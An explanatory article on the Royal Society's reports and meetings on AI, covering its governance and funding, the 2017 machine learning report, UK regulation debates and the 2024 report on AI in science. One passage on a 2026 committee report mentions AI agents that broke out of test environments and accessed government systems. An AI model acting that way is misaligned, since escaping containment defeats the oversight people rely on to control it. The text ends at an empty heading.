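# The Royal Society's reports and meetings on machine learning and AI

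## What is the Royal Society, and how does it work on AI?

The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences. It is a registered charity and a self-governing body of elected scientists that honours and funds research and advises government and the public. Since 2015, its policy advice has covered artificial intelligence (AI). Most of that work is in two long reports, one on machine learning in 2017 and one on AI in scientific research in 2024. The Society has also held meetings, commissioned studies and published shorter statements on AI.

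Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns a task from examples and data instead of following hand-written rules. The Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017) includes spam filtering among its everyday examples. A programmer gives the system a large sample of messages already labelled as spam or not spam, and the system learns how certain words and senders go with each label. It then sorts new mail, and adjusts when users correct it. A large language model is a machine learning system trained on very large amounts of text, mainly by predicting what comes next. It can write, answer questions and produce code. The 2017 report called machine learning "narrow AI" because each system learned a particular function from specific data. That description was fair at the time, but it fits large language models badly because a single model handles many different tasks.

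### Fellows, Council and President

Royal charters of 1662, 1663 and 1669 incorporated the Society, and a supplemental charter of 2012 is now its governing document. Its members are called Fellows (FRS), and existing Fellows elect new ones for life. Scientists based abroad may become Foreign Members.

The Royal Society's *Standing up for science* (2025), the trustees' report for the year to March 2025, describes how elections to the Society work. Two Fellows nominate a candidate. Eleven subject committees assess the candidates' careers and their 20 best papers, then vote on shortlists. Council, the governing body, confirms the final list, and the Fellows vote in a confidential ballot. A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes to be elected. In 2024 there were around 650 candidates for the Fellowship and over 100 for Foreign Membership, of whom 94, or roughly one in eight, were elected. The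 Royal Society (2026) announced over 90 more in May 2026.

Council has between 20 and 24 members, all unpaid Fellows. It decides the Society's strategic direction and leaves daily management to an Executive Director, who had 293 paid staff in March 2025. Each year, Fellows choose six ordinary members of Council from a slate of 12 that Council has approved. The President, Sir Paul Nurse, chairs Council. He began a five-year term on 1 December 2025, succeeding Sir Adrian Smith. Nurse was the only candidate on the Fellows' yes-or-no ballot, and the Royal Society (2024) reported 90% in favour, 6% against and 4% abstaining.

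The Society is therefore self-governing but not a direct democracy. Fellows who want it to take a position, as 42 mathematicians did on AI in September 2026, have to persuade Council.

### Money and independence

The Society's income in 2024/25 was £157.6 million. About three quarters of it, £117.5 million, came from the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Investments brought in £21.9 million, journals and conferences £11.1 million, and donations and legacies £0.6 million. A year earlier, the department also gave the Society £250 million for a new fellowship scheme. The Society expects to spend that money over 20 years.

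The Royal Society depends heavily on this funding, although its *Charity* page lists "independence from Government and other organisations" among its strengths. It passes most of the money on to others. That year it spent £112.6 million on research grants and £6.4 million, about 4% of its total spending, on scientific advice for policy. Some of the policy work also began with private money. According to the Potter Foundation's *The Royal Society*, a gift from the foundation enabled the Society to establish its Science Policy Centre, which opened in the run-up to the Society's 350th anniversary in 2010.

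A government that disliked the Society's advice could cut its grants. The trustees list a significant loss of income among their principal risks, and one of their safeguards is maintaining relationships with key government contacts and funders. So the Society has a reason to be tactful with the department that funded it and also ran AI policy in 2024/25. This isn't evidence that ministers have shaped any of its AI reports.

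For AI in particular, the Society's ties to industry probably deserve more attention. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sat on the panel behind the 2017 report and is now a Fellow. Three academics on the same panel took jobs at Amazon, DeepMind and Uber during the project. In November 2024 the Society co-hosted a forum on AI for science with Google DeepMind. Some of this is hard to avoid, since much of the expertise is in those companies. In response, the Society has panel members declare conflicts of interest and act as individuals. The 2017 report lists their affiliations and job changes but not their declarations.

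The Society also campaigns for public spending on research, so it has an interest of its own when it recommends more research funding, in AI or any other field.

### How a policy report comes about

A standing committee of the Royal Society's Council chooses the subjects of its reports. According to the Society's *Science Policy Committee* page, this committee "determines and directs" the science policy programme, with advice from a separate expert committee. It considers AI alongside other subjects, and the Society's list of projects includes both industrial waste heat and the effect of AI on education. The brief for the machine learning project, which began in November 2015, was to examine the technology's potential over the next five to ten years and the barriers to achieving it.

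The Society then appoints a working group, the panel of experts that steers the report. Peter Donnelly, a statistician at Oxford, chaired the 2017 group. Only five of its 14 members were Fellows at the time, and the others included a law professor, a cognitive scientist and several machine learning researchers. The phrase "the Royal Society's view" can therefore mislead, because a mixed panel develops the report's views and the Fellowship as a whole never votes on the text. The 2024 report followed the same model. Alison Noble, a biomedical engineer at Oxford, led its working group, and members again acted in a personal capacity.

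Staff do much of the next step, gathering evidence. For the 2017 report, the Society held expert workshops, including one at a leading machine learning conference and one with the environment department, and ran a hackathon with a partner organisation. It counted 500 practitioners who took part, 1,500 wider contributions from public dialogue participants and people at expert workshops, 15,000 attendances at public events, and 60,000 "digital interactions". The last two figures measure outreach and are little guide to the evidence, because watching a video of a lecture contributes nothing to a report's findings.

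The Society also commissions research it cannot easily do itself. In 2017 the polling company Ipsos MORI studied public attitudes for it. The later report, *Science in the Age of AI*, drew on a worldwide analysis of patents, a historical literature review and a commissioned taxonomy of AI uses in science. Staff also interviewed Fellows and held workshops on topics from large language models to immersive technologies. More than 100 scientists took part in the research, according to the Royal Society's project page, *Science in the age of AI*.

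A draft then goes to independent reviewers. The 2017 review panel had four members: a technology investor, a law professor, a machine learning professor and a philosopher. The Society asked them to referee the technical content and presentation, but did not ask them to endorse the conclusions or recommendations. *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), the Royal Society's press statement for its 2024 report, uses the word "peer-reviewed" without explaining it. If the later reviewers followed the 2017 rule, they checked whether the science was right and left the working group and Council to judge whether the policy advice was wise.

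As the last step before publication, Council approves the panel's report, which makes it the Society's own. The whole process took 17 months for the machine learning report, from November 2015 to April 2017. That is quick for a committee of busy professors, but the field can change a great deal in that time.

After publishing a report, the Society's staff and Fellows take the findings to people who might act on them. The Royal Society's *Advising policy makers* page describes this as building relationships with ministers, parliamentarians, select committees and civil servants across the UK's four administrations. A pairing scheme supports this work, and in 2025 it brought together 30 scientists, 15 civil servants and 14 parliamentarians. More visibly, the Society also gives talks to specialist audiences. Craig (2017), then the Society's director of science policy, presented the first report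 in *Machine learning*, a talk to the Foundation for Science and Technology, which is a discussion forum for politicians, officials, business and researchers. Chowdhury (2024), in *AI in research*, presented the second report to the UK Research Integrity Office five months after publication. The Society also took the 2024 work to an event in Paris with UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency.

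The Society's reports have no legal force. It can advise a minister, a regulator or a university, but none of them has to follow the advice or even reply. Its influence rests on its reputation, its access and its claim to speak from evidence. The trustees' report describes the aim as robust scientific advice "without advocating policy specifics". The AI reports do not quite fit that description, because they contain many specifics. In the 2017 report, for example, the Society asked the business department, by name, to review its support networks for small firms.

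A Royal Society report does not remain the Society's position forever. For example, the Society's *Machine learning* project page now carries a notice that it is archived and may not give the current view.

### Forums, emergency groups, statements and evidence

The Society also holds scientific forums for exchanging ideas, since long reports may not be the best format for a fast-moving subject. The 2017 Sackler Forum, held with the US National Academy of Sciences, brought British and American researchers together to discuss machine learning, and the Society counted it among the practitioner events that fed into its report that year. The summary of a later meeting in the same bilateral series, the National Academy of Sciences' *2024 US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025), describes sessions followed by breakout discussions, and makes clear that the organisers did not design the meeting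 to produce conclusions or recommendations. Remarks made at a forum therefore represent the speaker's views, not the academies'.

In an emergency, the Society can convene experts much faster. During the Covid-19 pandemic it set up DELVE (Data Evaluation and Learning for Viral Epidemics), a multidisciplinary group that used data to learn from how different countries were handling the virus. According to ML@CL, a machine learning group at the University of Cambridge, DELVE ran through 2020 and advised the government and SAGE, the UK's scientific advisory group for emergencies. AI was more the background to this work than its subject, but DELVE is a useful precedent for anyone who thinks the Society should respond to AI faster than a 17-month report allows.

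Joint statements with other academies are shorter still. The Royal Society's *Global Networks* page dates the annual meetings of the G7 countries' science academies, later joined by the G20's, to 2005. The academies agree short texts on a few topics and send them to heads of government before the summit. AI was one of six topics in April 2024. In 2026 the G7 academies' core topics were the Arctic, brain health and large satellite constellations, not AI. Because several academies must agree on each statement, the language tends to be general.

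The Society also gives evidence to parliamentary committees, in writing or in person. In November 2024, its President appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to discuss what the autumn budget meant for science. Unlike readers of a report, committee members can question a witness about weak points. A committee cannot make the government follow its advice either, but the government normally replies to committee reports, while the Society cannot count on a reply to its own.

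### Chronology, 2015 to 2026

- May 2015: the Society holds a conference on machine learning.
- November 2015: it launches its machine learning policy project.
- Early 2017: the Sackler Forum meets.
- April 2017: the Society publishes its report on machine learning.
- 2017: with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, it publishes a report on data governance, the rules and institutions that decide who may use data and how.
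- March 2019: it publishes a report on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse sensitive data without exposing it, and follows it with a second in 2023.
- 2020: DELVE advises on the pandemic.
- December 2020: a report on digital technology and the planet sets out how AI and data systems could help to tackle climate change.
- April 2024: the G7 academies issue a joint statement on AI.
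- May 2024: the Society publishes "Science in the age of AI".
- June 2024: the US-UK forum takes up the same theme.
- November 2024: the Society and Google DeepMind host the AI for Science Forum.
- 2025: a report on disability technology looks at how data-driven digital tools can help disabled people live independently.
- September 2026: 42 mathematicians among the Fellows and Foreign Members ask the Society to declare the pace of AI development an emergency.
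- October 2026: the Society holds a meeting on AI and mathematics.

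## What did the 2017 machine learning report recommend, and what came of it?

In April 2017 the Society published "Machine learning: the power and promise of computers that learn by example". Its working group wanted Britain to adopt machine learning quickly and safely, which it thought would require better access to data, more trained people, help for business and continued public confidence. The group also advised against a general system of regulation for machine learning, which has since been the most challenged of its recommendations.

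Peter Donnelly's group began with two members from business, Hassabis and the entrepreneur Hermann Hauser, who co-founded the investment firm Amadeus Capital Partners. Three of its academics took company jobs during the project: Yee-Whye Teh (DeepMind, August 2016), Neil Lawrence (Amazon, September 2016) and Zoubin Ghahramani (Uber, March 2017). By publication, five of the 14 members had business roles, while the Royal Society's list of the group's members includes nobody from a regulator, a trade union or a consumer group. The group warned that companies were hiring so many academics that the field could become a "research monoculture", and its own members' moves were examples of this hiring.

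### What the public thought

The Society commissioned research on what the public thought of machine learning because there was little evidence on the subject. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) reports the results. The company interviewed 978 people aged 15 and over at home across Great Britain in January and February 2016, and weighted the answers to match the population. Only 9% had heard the term "machine learning" (14% of men and 4% of women), and 3% felt they knew a great deal or a fair amount about it. But 89% had heard of at least one of eight applications. Speech recognition was the best known, at 76%, and stock market investment the least known, at 30%.

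Asked about machine learning in general, 29% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, 29% thought the opposite and 36% thought them equal. Opinion on particular uses was much less balanced:

| Application | Benefits greater | Equal | Risks greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition on CCTV to catch criminals | 61% | 18% | 15% |
| Computers that recognise speech and answer questions | 54% | 27% | 13% |
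| Analysis of medical records to help diagnosis | 40% | 23% | 30% |
| Robots that adapt to the home, for example to help care for older people | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Driverless vehicles | 27% | 22% | 45% |
| Advertisements based on web browsing | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Military robots that make their own decisions | 22% | 23% | 48% |
| Stock market investment | 18% | 31% | 41% |

These are first reactions to one-line descriptions, and the wording affects them. For example, "to catch criminals" describes a benefit of facial recognition but none of its drawbacks.

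Ipsos MORI ran the public dialogue as two events in London and Birmingham, each lasting a Friday evening and a Saturday, and two shorter evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. Participants worked through cases in areas such as health, policing, education and art. They asked who stood to gain, what the people behind a system intended, whether machine learning was necessary, and whether a human would make the final decision. They liked algorithms that spot fraud, for example, but were much more hesitant about algorithms that warn people about their spending. They saw no point in machine-written poetry. They worried that the technology could harm them, replace them, make services impersonal or restrict their choices. Participants kept bringing up job losses even though the facilitators had not introduced the subject.

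The working group concluded from this that people judge individual applications and have no single view of the technology. That seems right, and the group later used it in its argument about regulation. The group also recommended that big research programmes pay for public engagement and that postgraduates in machine learning study ethics.

### The recommendations and the reasons for them

The working group started with data, because machine learning systems can't be built without examples to learn from. It asked the government to continue opening up public data and to treat the most valuable datasets, such as health records, as strategic assets. For data too sensitive to publish, it recommended giving named users access under binding legal conditions, as UK Biobank, a large store of volunteers' health data, already did. It wanted publicly funded research data to be open by default, and funders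 to pay for preparing it.

Data needs to be usable as well as open. Datasets have gaps and mislabelled fields, and cleaning them can take up much of a project. Users also need metadata, which describes where the data came from, what it means and what restrictions apply. Thousands of technical standards existed, but each covered a tiny part of the problem, so the group asked the government to help create open standards that suited both machines and people.

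On skills, the group saw three needs. Everyone would need a basic understanding of machine learning, so it asked for schools to start teaching key concepts within five years. Its outline started at age seven with what a computer program is, and ended at 18 with the consequences of false positives and false negatives. Employers needed what the group called "informed users", people who know their own field and can choose a suitable algorithm. The drug company GSK had reported that a quarter of its data science vacancies had stayed empty for 18 months. Government-funded masters courses looked like the fastest remedy, since people already in work could take them. Universities also needed research leaders, so the group asked for machine learning to have priority in the 1,000 extra PhD places announced in the government's March 2017 Budget, and for more money if those places weren't enough.

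Business uptake was patchy. The group named manufacturing, pharmaceuticals, law, energy, cities and transport as sectors where publicly funded research challenges could speed it up, and wanted advisers to small firms to know enough about machine learning to help them. It also suggested that government buy from start-ups, because a public contract brings income, experience with customers and a reputation. It also worried that British start-ups sold themselves too early. Google had bought DeepMind, Apple VocalIQ, Microsoft SwiftKey and Twitter Magic Pony.

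The research recommendations have lasted best. The group asked funders to support work on technical problems that also bore on public trust, including these five:

- **Interpretability** means being able to find out why a system gave a particular answer. The group described a hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. They did survive more often, but only because doctors treated them more intensively. Had a hospital used the model without looking inside it, those patients could have received less care.
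- **Robustness** means working properly in conditions unlike the training data. Developers usually hold back part of their data as a test, which reveals little about cases that neither part contains.
- **Privacy** research looks for ways to learn from data without exposing individuals. One method, differential privacy, adds random noise that hides each person's record but leaves the overall pattern mostly intact. Another, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted.
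- **Fairness** is hard because deleting a sensitive attribute doesn't remove its influence. A system that never sees an applicant's race can still work it out from address, occupation and parents' birthplaces.
- **Causality** research tries to get from correlation to cause, which anyone deciding whether to intervene needs to know. The asthma case shows why.

The group also listed human-machine interaction and security. It noted a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, since simple rules are easy to follow but neural networks are often more accurate. Publishing a system's code would not fully explain what it does, because that depends on what it learned from its training data.

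### The argument against a general AI regulator

The working group thought it was "not appropriate to set up governance structures for machine learning per se", for three reasons. Machine learning algorithms are computer programs with an enormous range of uses, and governing them all would be "odd, unwieldy, and intrusive". Most of those uses, such as running a warehouse or planning a journey, are uncontroversial. Where there are hard questions, the answers depend on the setting, so regulation should be sector-specific, with transport bodies handling the testing of vehicles, medical regulators the validation of diagnostic tools, and financial regulators lending.

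Yet the same group wanted a new general framework for data. The University of Oxford's announcement of the report, *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society*, lists both positions. The group explained that they concern different questions. A data body might decide whether a lender may use a certain dataset for mortgage decisions, but it should not matter to that body whether the lender then uses a decision tree or a neural network. Whether the lender must be able to explain a refusal is a question about the trained system, and the need for an explanation may differ between mortgages and film recommendations.

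The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens the first of the three reasons. People use data at least as widely as algorithms, so if wide use makes general governance unwieldy, the problem applies to both. The argument depends on the third reason, that the hard questions vary by setting.

The public research only partly supports this position. Participants in the dialogue preferred safeguards on particular uses to regulation of machine learning as a whole. But most expected some government involvement and tended to favour an independent regulator or regulators, and one person in Huddersfield asked whether any body was "just looking at this sort of thing". In the survey, 37% wanted private development under rules, 34% wanted public funding and 12% wanted private development with no rules. Ipsos MORI found no consensus on what regulation should look like.

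Six years later, in March 2023, the Conservative government took a similar approach in its white paper "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. It proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new legal duty. Ministers also planned a central team to monitor risks and look for gaps between regulators, which the Society's group had not suggested. The similarity is not evidence that the Society influenced the policy, since relying on existing regulators was the cheapest option and suited a government that wanted light regulation.

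According to *AI*, a campaign page by the UK charity Glitch, the Labour government's 2024 King's Speech included a plan to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but the next King's Speech had no AI bill and instead included a bill to make regulators promote growth. The arrangement therefore stayed much as the white paper had described it, and two parliamentary committees examined it in 2026.

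The first was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, called the law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but nobody coordinates them, and people whose cases no regulator covers can be left without redress. The committee's examples include the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and face scanning in public places without consent. Such scanning is close to the application that respondents to the 2016 survey liked best. The committee also objected that developers can pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to prevent harm. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its special adviser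 was the legal scholar Karen Yeung. The Society's working group had cited her talk at the 2017 Sackler Forum on the social cost of giving up privacy.

In November a committee of MPs addressed AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and identifies ten gaps. For instance, nobody in government has the legal power to examine a model before release or halt its deployment. Developers need not report incidents or have their safety claims independently verified. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation.

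These gaps weaken the 2017 argument because Donnelly's group assumed that each system did one job and would therefore have a natural regulator. A large language model that drafts contracts, discusses symptoms and writes software has no single natural regulator. The financial regulator can check how a bank uses the model, but the company trains it, perhaps with faults, and decides to release it before any sector is involved. Medical and transport regulators are also not going to deal with incidents like those the committee reports, in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems.

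There is still a good case for sector rules. A medicines regulator is likely to know more about diagnosis than a general AI body, and the human rights committee itself wants rules that vary with the risk of each use. Some of the present failures may come from a lack of money rather than from the design. At least 13 UK regulators have remits that touch AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The regulators told the human rights committee that legal powers alone would not be enough, and that they needed more funding and closer cooperation. A new regulator without staff would have the same trouble. British law also has limited reach over frontier developers, most of which are based in the United States or China. Rough's House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety* (2026), points out that people still disagree about what the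 risks are and how best to reduce them, which is a reason to be careful about fixing detailed rules in statute.

On balance, the 2017 advice works for applications but not for general-purpose models. It was also incomplete, because the group accepted that some sectors might have no suitable regulator but did not recommend who should identify those sectors or fill the gap. For example, a witness said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools. Sector rules can coexist with a law for frontier developers, and the business committee recommends combining several approaches.

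### Data governance: two new bodies, neither with powers

The Society and the British Academy published their report on data governance, "Data management and use", in June 2017. They proposed "human flourishing" as the overarching principle and recommended a new body to oversee the whole field, advise those who make the rules and spot gaps. In the November 2017 Budget, the government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body with a similar purpose.

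The idea for the CDEI was older than the academies' report. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had called for a council of data ethics in early 2016, and the Conservative manifesto of May 2017 promised a commission on data use and ethics. The academies probably strengthened the case for such a body and helped to define its job.

The CDEI stayed inside a government department and never gained the statutory footing that ministers had planned. In 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Some of its work continued what the Society had begun in 2016. The CDEI polled 4,000 people for *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the third round of a repeated survey, and interviewed another 200 who are largely offline. In the foreword, the AI minister, Viscount Camrose, called public opinion "context dependent", much as the Society's working group had.

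The Society's part in the Ada Lovelace Institute is easier to document. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable funder of social research, set up the institute in 2018 to study how data and AI affect society, and both academies were founding partners. Unlike the CDEI, the institute is independent of government. But it can only research and persuade, and like the CDEI, it has no power to require anyone to change how they use data.

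### Advanced training: the recommendation that came closest to being met

In October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall, a Fellow of the Society, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive, published a review of the UK's AI industry for the government. They proposed a masters programme in AI starting with 300 students, and at least 200 extra PhD places a year. The government took up both ideas in its AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry made in April 2018, and set a target of 1,000 government-supported PhD places by 2025. In 2019 the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, announced 16 new centres for doctoral training in AI. The government later paid for conversion courses that let graduates of other subjects move into AI and data science.

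This is close to what Donnelly's group had asked for, and Hall and Pesenti cited the Society's report, but it is harder to tell how much difference the report made. Ministers had commissioned the review in March 2017, a month before the Society published, and had already announced 1,000 PhD places across all subjects. Employers were complaining about the same shortage. Hall and Pesenti also wanted industry to fund the masters courses, whereas the Society had asked the government to. Most likely, the Society gave a respected, early statement of a case that several people were making at once.

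### Schools: a five-year goal that slipped

The Society had more of a track record in schools. Its 2012 report "Shut down or restart?" reviewed the teaching of computing, and England then replaced its information technology curriculum with one in computing. A follow-up review in November 2017 found that the new subject had too few trained teachers and called for a tenfold increase in funding. In that month's Budget the government committed £84 million to computing education, including training for 8,000 teachers. The review and the Budget came less than a fortnight apart, so ministers are very unlikely to have been reacting to the published text, but the Society had been pressing the point for years.

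The 2017 goal of bringing machine learning into school teaching within five years went much less well. In January 2025 the Society held a roundtable on AI literacy, which it summarised in *Education in the age of AI*. The summary records the speakers' opinions, not necessarily the Society's. The speakers described a "literacy vacuum" in which everyone agreed that pupils should learn about AI, but not on what they should know. They said that computing lessons had swung between coding and basic digital skills, that specialist teachers were still scarce, and that a single computer science GCSE, an exam taken at 16, did not appeal to enough pupils.

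The speakers' idea of AI literacy was broader than the 2017 outline. They wanted pupils to learn more probability, because models work with likelihoods, and to get more practice with data. They also wanted pupils to judge whether a source is credible, recognise bias, and decide when not to use AI, which matters far more now that chatbots can do pupils' homework. They thought teachers of every subject should help teach these skills.

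The summary describes an AI project at Parliament Hill School, a London state school with about 1,200 pupils. Students trained simple models to tell objects apart and tested whether AI could distinguish voices, and nine teachers took training in AI. The project began with the students and relied on a parent volunteer, and the school was short of computing specialists and devices. Most schools can't count on that kind of initiative and help, so the speakers wanted AI literacy in the national curriculum and in school inspections.

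After an independent review that drew more than 7,000 responses, the government said in November 2025 that it would replace the computer science GCSE with a broader one in computing and explore a qualification in data science and AI for students over 16. This fits the Society's advice that the next curriculum reform should take account of machine learning, but with so many respondents nobody can trace the decision to the Society. Schools in England are due to start teaching the revised curriculum in September 2028, about 11 years after the 2017 report.

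## What has the Society found about AI in scientific research?

The 2017 report was mostly about AI in business, public services and schools. The Society turned to scientific research in 2019, when it published a short paper with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. "The AI revolution in scientific research" gave examples of what machine learning could already do for scientists, such as predicting the structures of proteins from genomic data and finding patterns in astronomical data. The full-length report, "Science in the age of AI", followed in May 2024. By then scientists were also using chatbots, and Alison Noble's working group spent much of its report on whether the results were trustworthy.

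### The evidence behind the 2024 report

Noble's group had nine members, three of them Fellows. Abigail Sellen came from Microsoft Research, and Chowdhury, the Society's head of policy for data and digital technologies, listed Siemens's head of research and development as another member. Technology companies were again represented, though less than in 2017.

Besides interviews and workshops, the group used a taxonomy of AI in science, a patent study, and a review of how earlier disruptive technologies had changed science and society. The group reports that AI is used in every field of science and engineering, most heavily in medicine, materials science, robotics, agriculture, genetics and computer science. It studied three cases in depth, covering climate science, materials science and the diagnosis of rare diseases. AI can find patterns in datasets too large for people to search, improve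 simulations and produce synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. The group expected language models to speed up routine jobs such as processing unstructured data, writing code and translating papers.

The consultancy IP Pragmatics did the patent study, which covered international filings up to 2021. These were its main numbers:

- About 74% of all AI patent filings came in the previous five years.
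- China contributed about 62% of the patents, while the US led on their value.
- The UK ranked tenth in the world.
- Within Europe, the UK came second to Germany in life sciences. The Royal Society put its share of the "AI life sciences market" at 14.7%, a loose phrase for a figure from a study of patents.

These numbers are a weak guide to how scientists use AI, because patents only record inventions that somebody wants to own. A biologist who uses a free protein-prediction tool doesn't file a patent for doing so. The study also stops a year before ChatGPT came out.

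### Why opaque tools can make findings less reliable

The group's main argument is about black boxes, systems whose outputs people can see but nobody can readily explain. In a simple statistical model, a reader can see which factors produce the answer and object if one of them is silly. A deep learning model may have millions of internal values, and reading them tells a researcher very little, so the researcher can't easily tell whether the model has found something about nature or only a quirk of the dataset. The hospital model in the 2017 report rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because it had learned such a quirk.

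Normally other scientists would catch the error by repeating the analysis or trying it on new data. For that they need the data, the code, enough computing power and a decent description of what the first team did. The group found that AI-based studies often fall short on these, so a wrong result can go uncorrected and others can build on it. Noble compared AI to a scientific peer who offers valuable insights, "but you would expect to be able to verify them yourself", and added that current AI studies don't always allow this.

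The data also cause problems. Telescopes and satellites produce petabytes (millions of gigabytes), too much to share easily, and different sensors record data in different forms. Biased inputs are likely to give biased outputs. Artificial data can contaminate a real dataset, and people can deliberately fabricate or poison data. For these reasons the group considered data curators essential, although few people planning an AI project would think of them first.

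One common error in AI studies is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data. In an invented example, a hospital team has 1,000 scans, with several from some patients. It uses 800 to train a model to detect a disease and keeps 200 for testing. But the team shuffled the scans without keeping each patient's together, so 120 of the 200 test scans come from people whose other scans are in the training set. The model has learned to recognise those people, perhaps by the shape of their bones, and which of them were ill, so it gets all 120 right. On the 80 scans of people who are not in the training set, it gets 56 right, or 70%.

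The team reports 176 correct out of 200, or 88%. At another hospital every patient is new, so the model will be right only about 70% of the time. Among 1,000 patients it will make about 300 mistakes, instead of the 120 the doctors expected. Suppose an older statistical method gets 75% right on any group of patients. The team's paper would show the model beating that method by 13 percentage points, but on new patients the model is 5 points worse.

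A second team using the same scans, code and split would get 88% again, so the result is reproducible but wrong. Finding the error requires checking how the first team divided the scans or testing the model on new patients, and many authors don't give the access needed for either. The error is easy to fix by putting all of each patient's scans on the same side of the split. Leakage is also common. In a 2023 survey, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that it had affected a total of 294 papers across 17 fields.

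### Private models, and being "good at AI"

Even when scientists share their data and code, others may be unable to check or repeat work that relies on a company's model. Scientists usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so nobody outside the company can rule out leakage. The company can also change or withdraw the model, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. The group worried about fairness as well as rigour, because few universities can afford to train a comparable model and researchers outside industry may not be able to compete.

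But companies have also given science some of its best tools. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the standard example, and DeepMind made a huge number of its predictions free to use. Reliability depends on how much a company discloses, and DeepMind disclosed far more about AlphaFold than most chatbot makers disclose about their products.

Finally, the group feared that career incentives would pressure scientists to be "good at AI" rather than "good at science". If funders and journals find AI exciting, a researcher gains by using it even where an older method works better. In the invented hospital example, the AI paper gets published and the older, better method looks obsolete. A subject expert who works with AI specialists might catch such an error, but gets little credit for that collaboration when applying for promotion. The group said only that incentives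 "may be" increasing this pressure, which is much harder to measure than missing code.

### Who should do what

The Royal Society's project page gives the report's four recommendations. The examples in the last column come from the press statement.

| Who should act | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, research funders and AI developers | Improve access to essential AI infrastructure | Shared computing and data resources in the style of CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European countries fund together |
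| Funders and AI developers | Make AI tools for research accessible and usable | AI training for researchers, and more work with developers |
| Research funders and scientific communities | Ensure that AI-based research follows open science principles | Agreements that let researchers see the data behind a model |
| Scientific communities | Build the capacity to oversee AI in science and ensure its ethical use | "Red teaming", in which testers try to get past a system's guardrails |

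The open science recommendation extends the 2017 group's request for open data from publicly funded research. It would also do more than the other recommendations to reduce leakage, because other scientists could check how the data was split between training and testing.

The fourth recommendation is addressed only to "scientific communities", a vague addressee with no budget or chief executive. None of the four recommendations deals with hiring or promotion, even though the group blamed incentives for part of the trouble. The group also left artificial general intelligence and the provision of high-performance computing out of the report, so it did not examine what is probably its most expensive request.

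### What the US–UK forum added

On 11 and 12 June 2024, two weeks after the Society published its report, British and American researchers met at the Society's building in London. The National Academy of Sciences' *An inflection point for scientific research* (2025) summarises their talks. Several speakers described cases in which openness had worked, and these cases support the argument of the Society's report.

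John Jumper of Google DeepMind said that AlphaFold built on decades of curated data in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. John Moult, a biologist at the University of Maryland, described CASP, the competition he co-founded to compare methods of predicting protein structure. Teams in CASP predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, which makes leakage very difficult because the answers aren't in anyone's training data. Moult acknowledged that the approach is harder to apply to other biological problems, such as understanding genetic variants. Kristin Persson of the University of California, Berkeley, talked about the Materials Project, a free database of material properties. On average, five papers a day cite it.

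Rémi Lam, also of Google DeepMind, said forecasters can run the new AI weather models without a supercomputer. This slightly eases the concern about computing raised in the report, although someone still has to train the models.

Tapio Schneider, a climate scientist at the California Institute of Technology, described science as a loop in which researchers build a model, use it to design an experiment or observation, and revise the model when the data come in. Schneider said AI tools could already speed up much of this loop and might one day automate all of it. Andy Cooper, a chemist at the University of Liverpool, had an early example of such automation, a mobile robot that carries out chemistry research autonomously.

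### The Society's rules for itself

The Society uses AI too. Its commitments are in the Royal Society's *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which has six guiding principles for staff:

- **Open-mindedness:** look for work that AI could make more efficient, especially onerous tasks.
- **Human accountability:** people stay responsible for the most critical scientific judgements and decisions.
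- **Transparency:** be open about where and how the Society uses AI.
- **Data stewardship:** use and store data ethically, securely and legally.
- **Quality assurance:** validate and review AI outputs, and make sure they are reproducible.
- **Adaptive governance:** keep oversight in place and update the approach as technology changes.

Read literally, the quality principle would rule out many everyday uses of commercial chatbots, such as drafting a summary of a meeting. This is because a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, and its maker may replace it next month. The Society has promised staff a detailed internal policy, which will need to define what counts as an output.

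The rules on grants probably matter more, because the Society awards over £100 million a year. In 2023 it joined other UK research funders in a common position on generative AI. Applicants may use generative AI tools but should acknowledge doing so. Reviewers must not put confidential applications into these tools or use them to write their assessments. The stricter rule for reviewers makes sense, because a reviewer who pastes an application into a chatbot may be giving someone else's unpublished idea to a company. The rule for applicants relies on their honesty, because nobody can reliably detect text written by AI.

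### Mathematics in the age of AI

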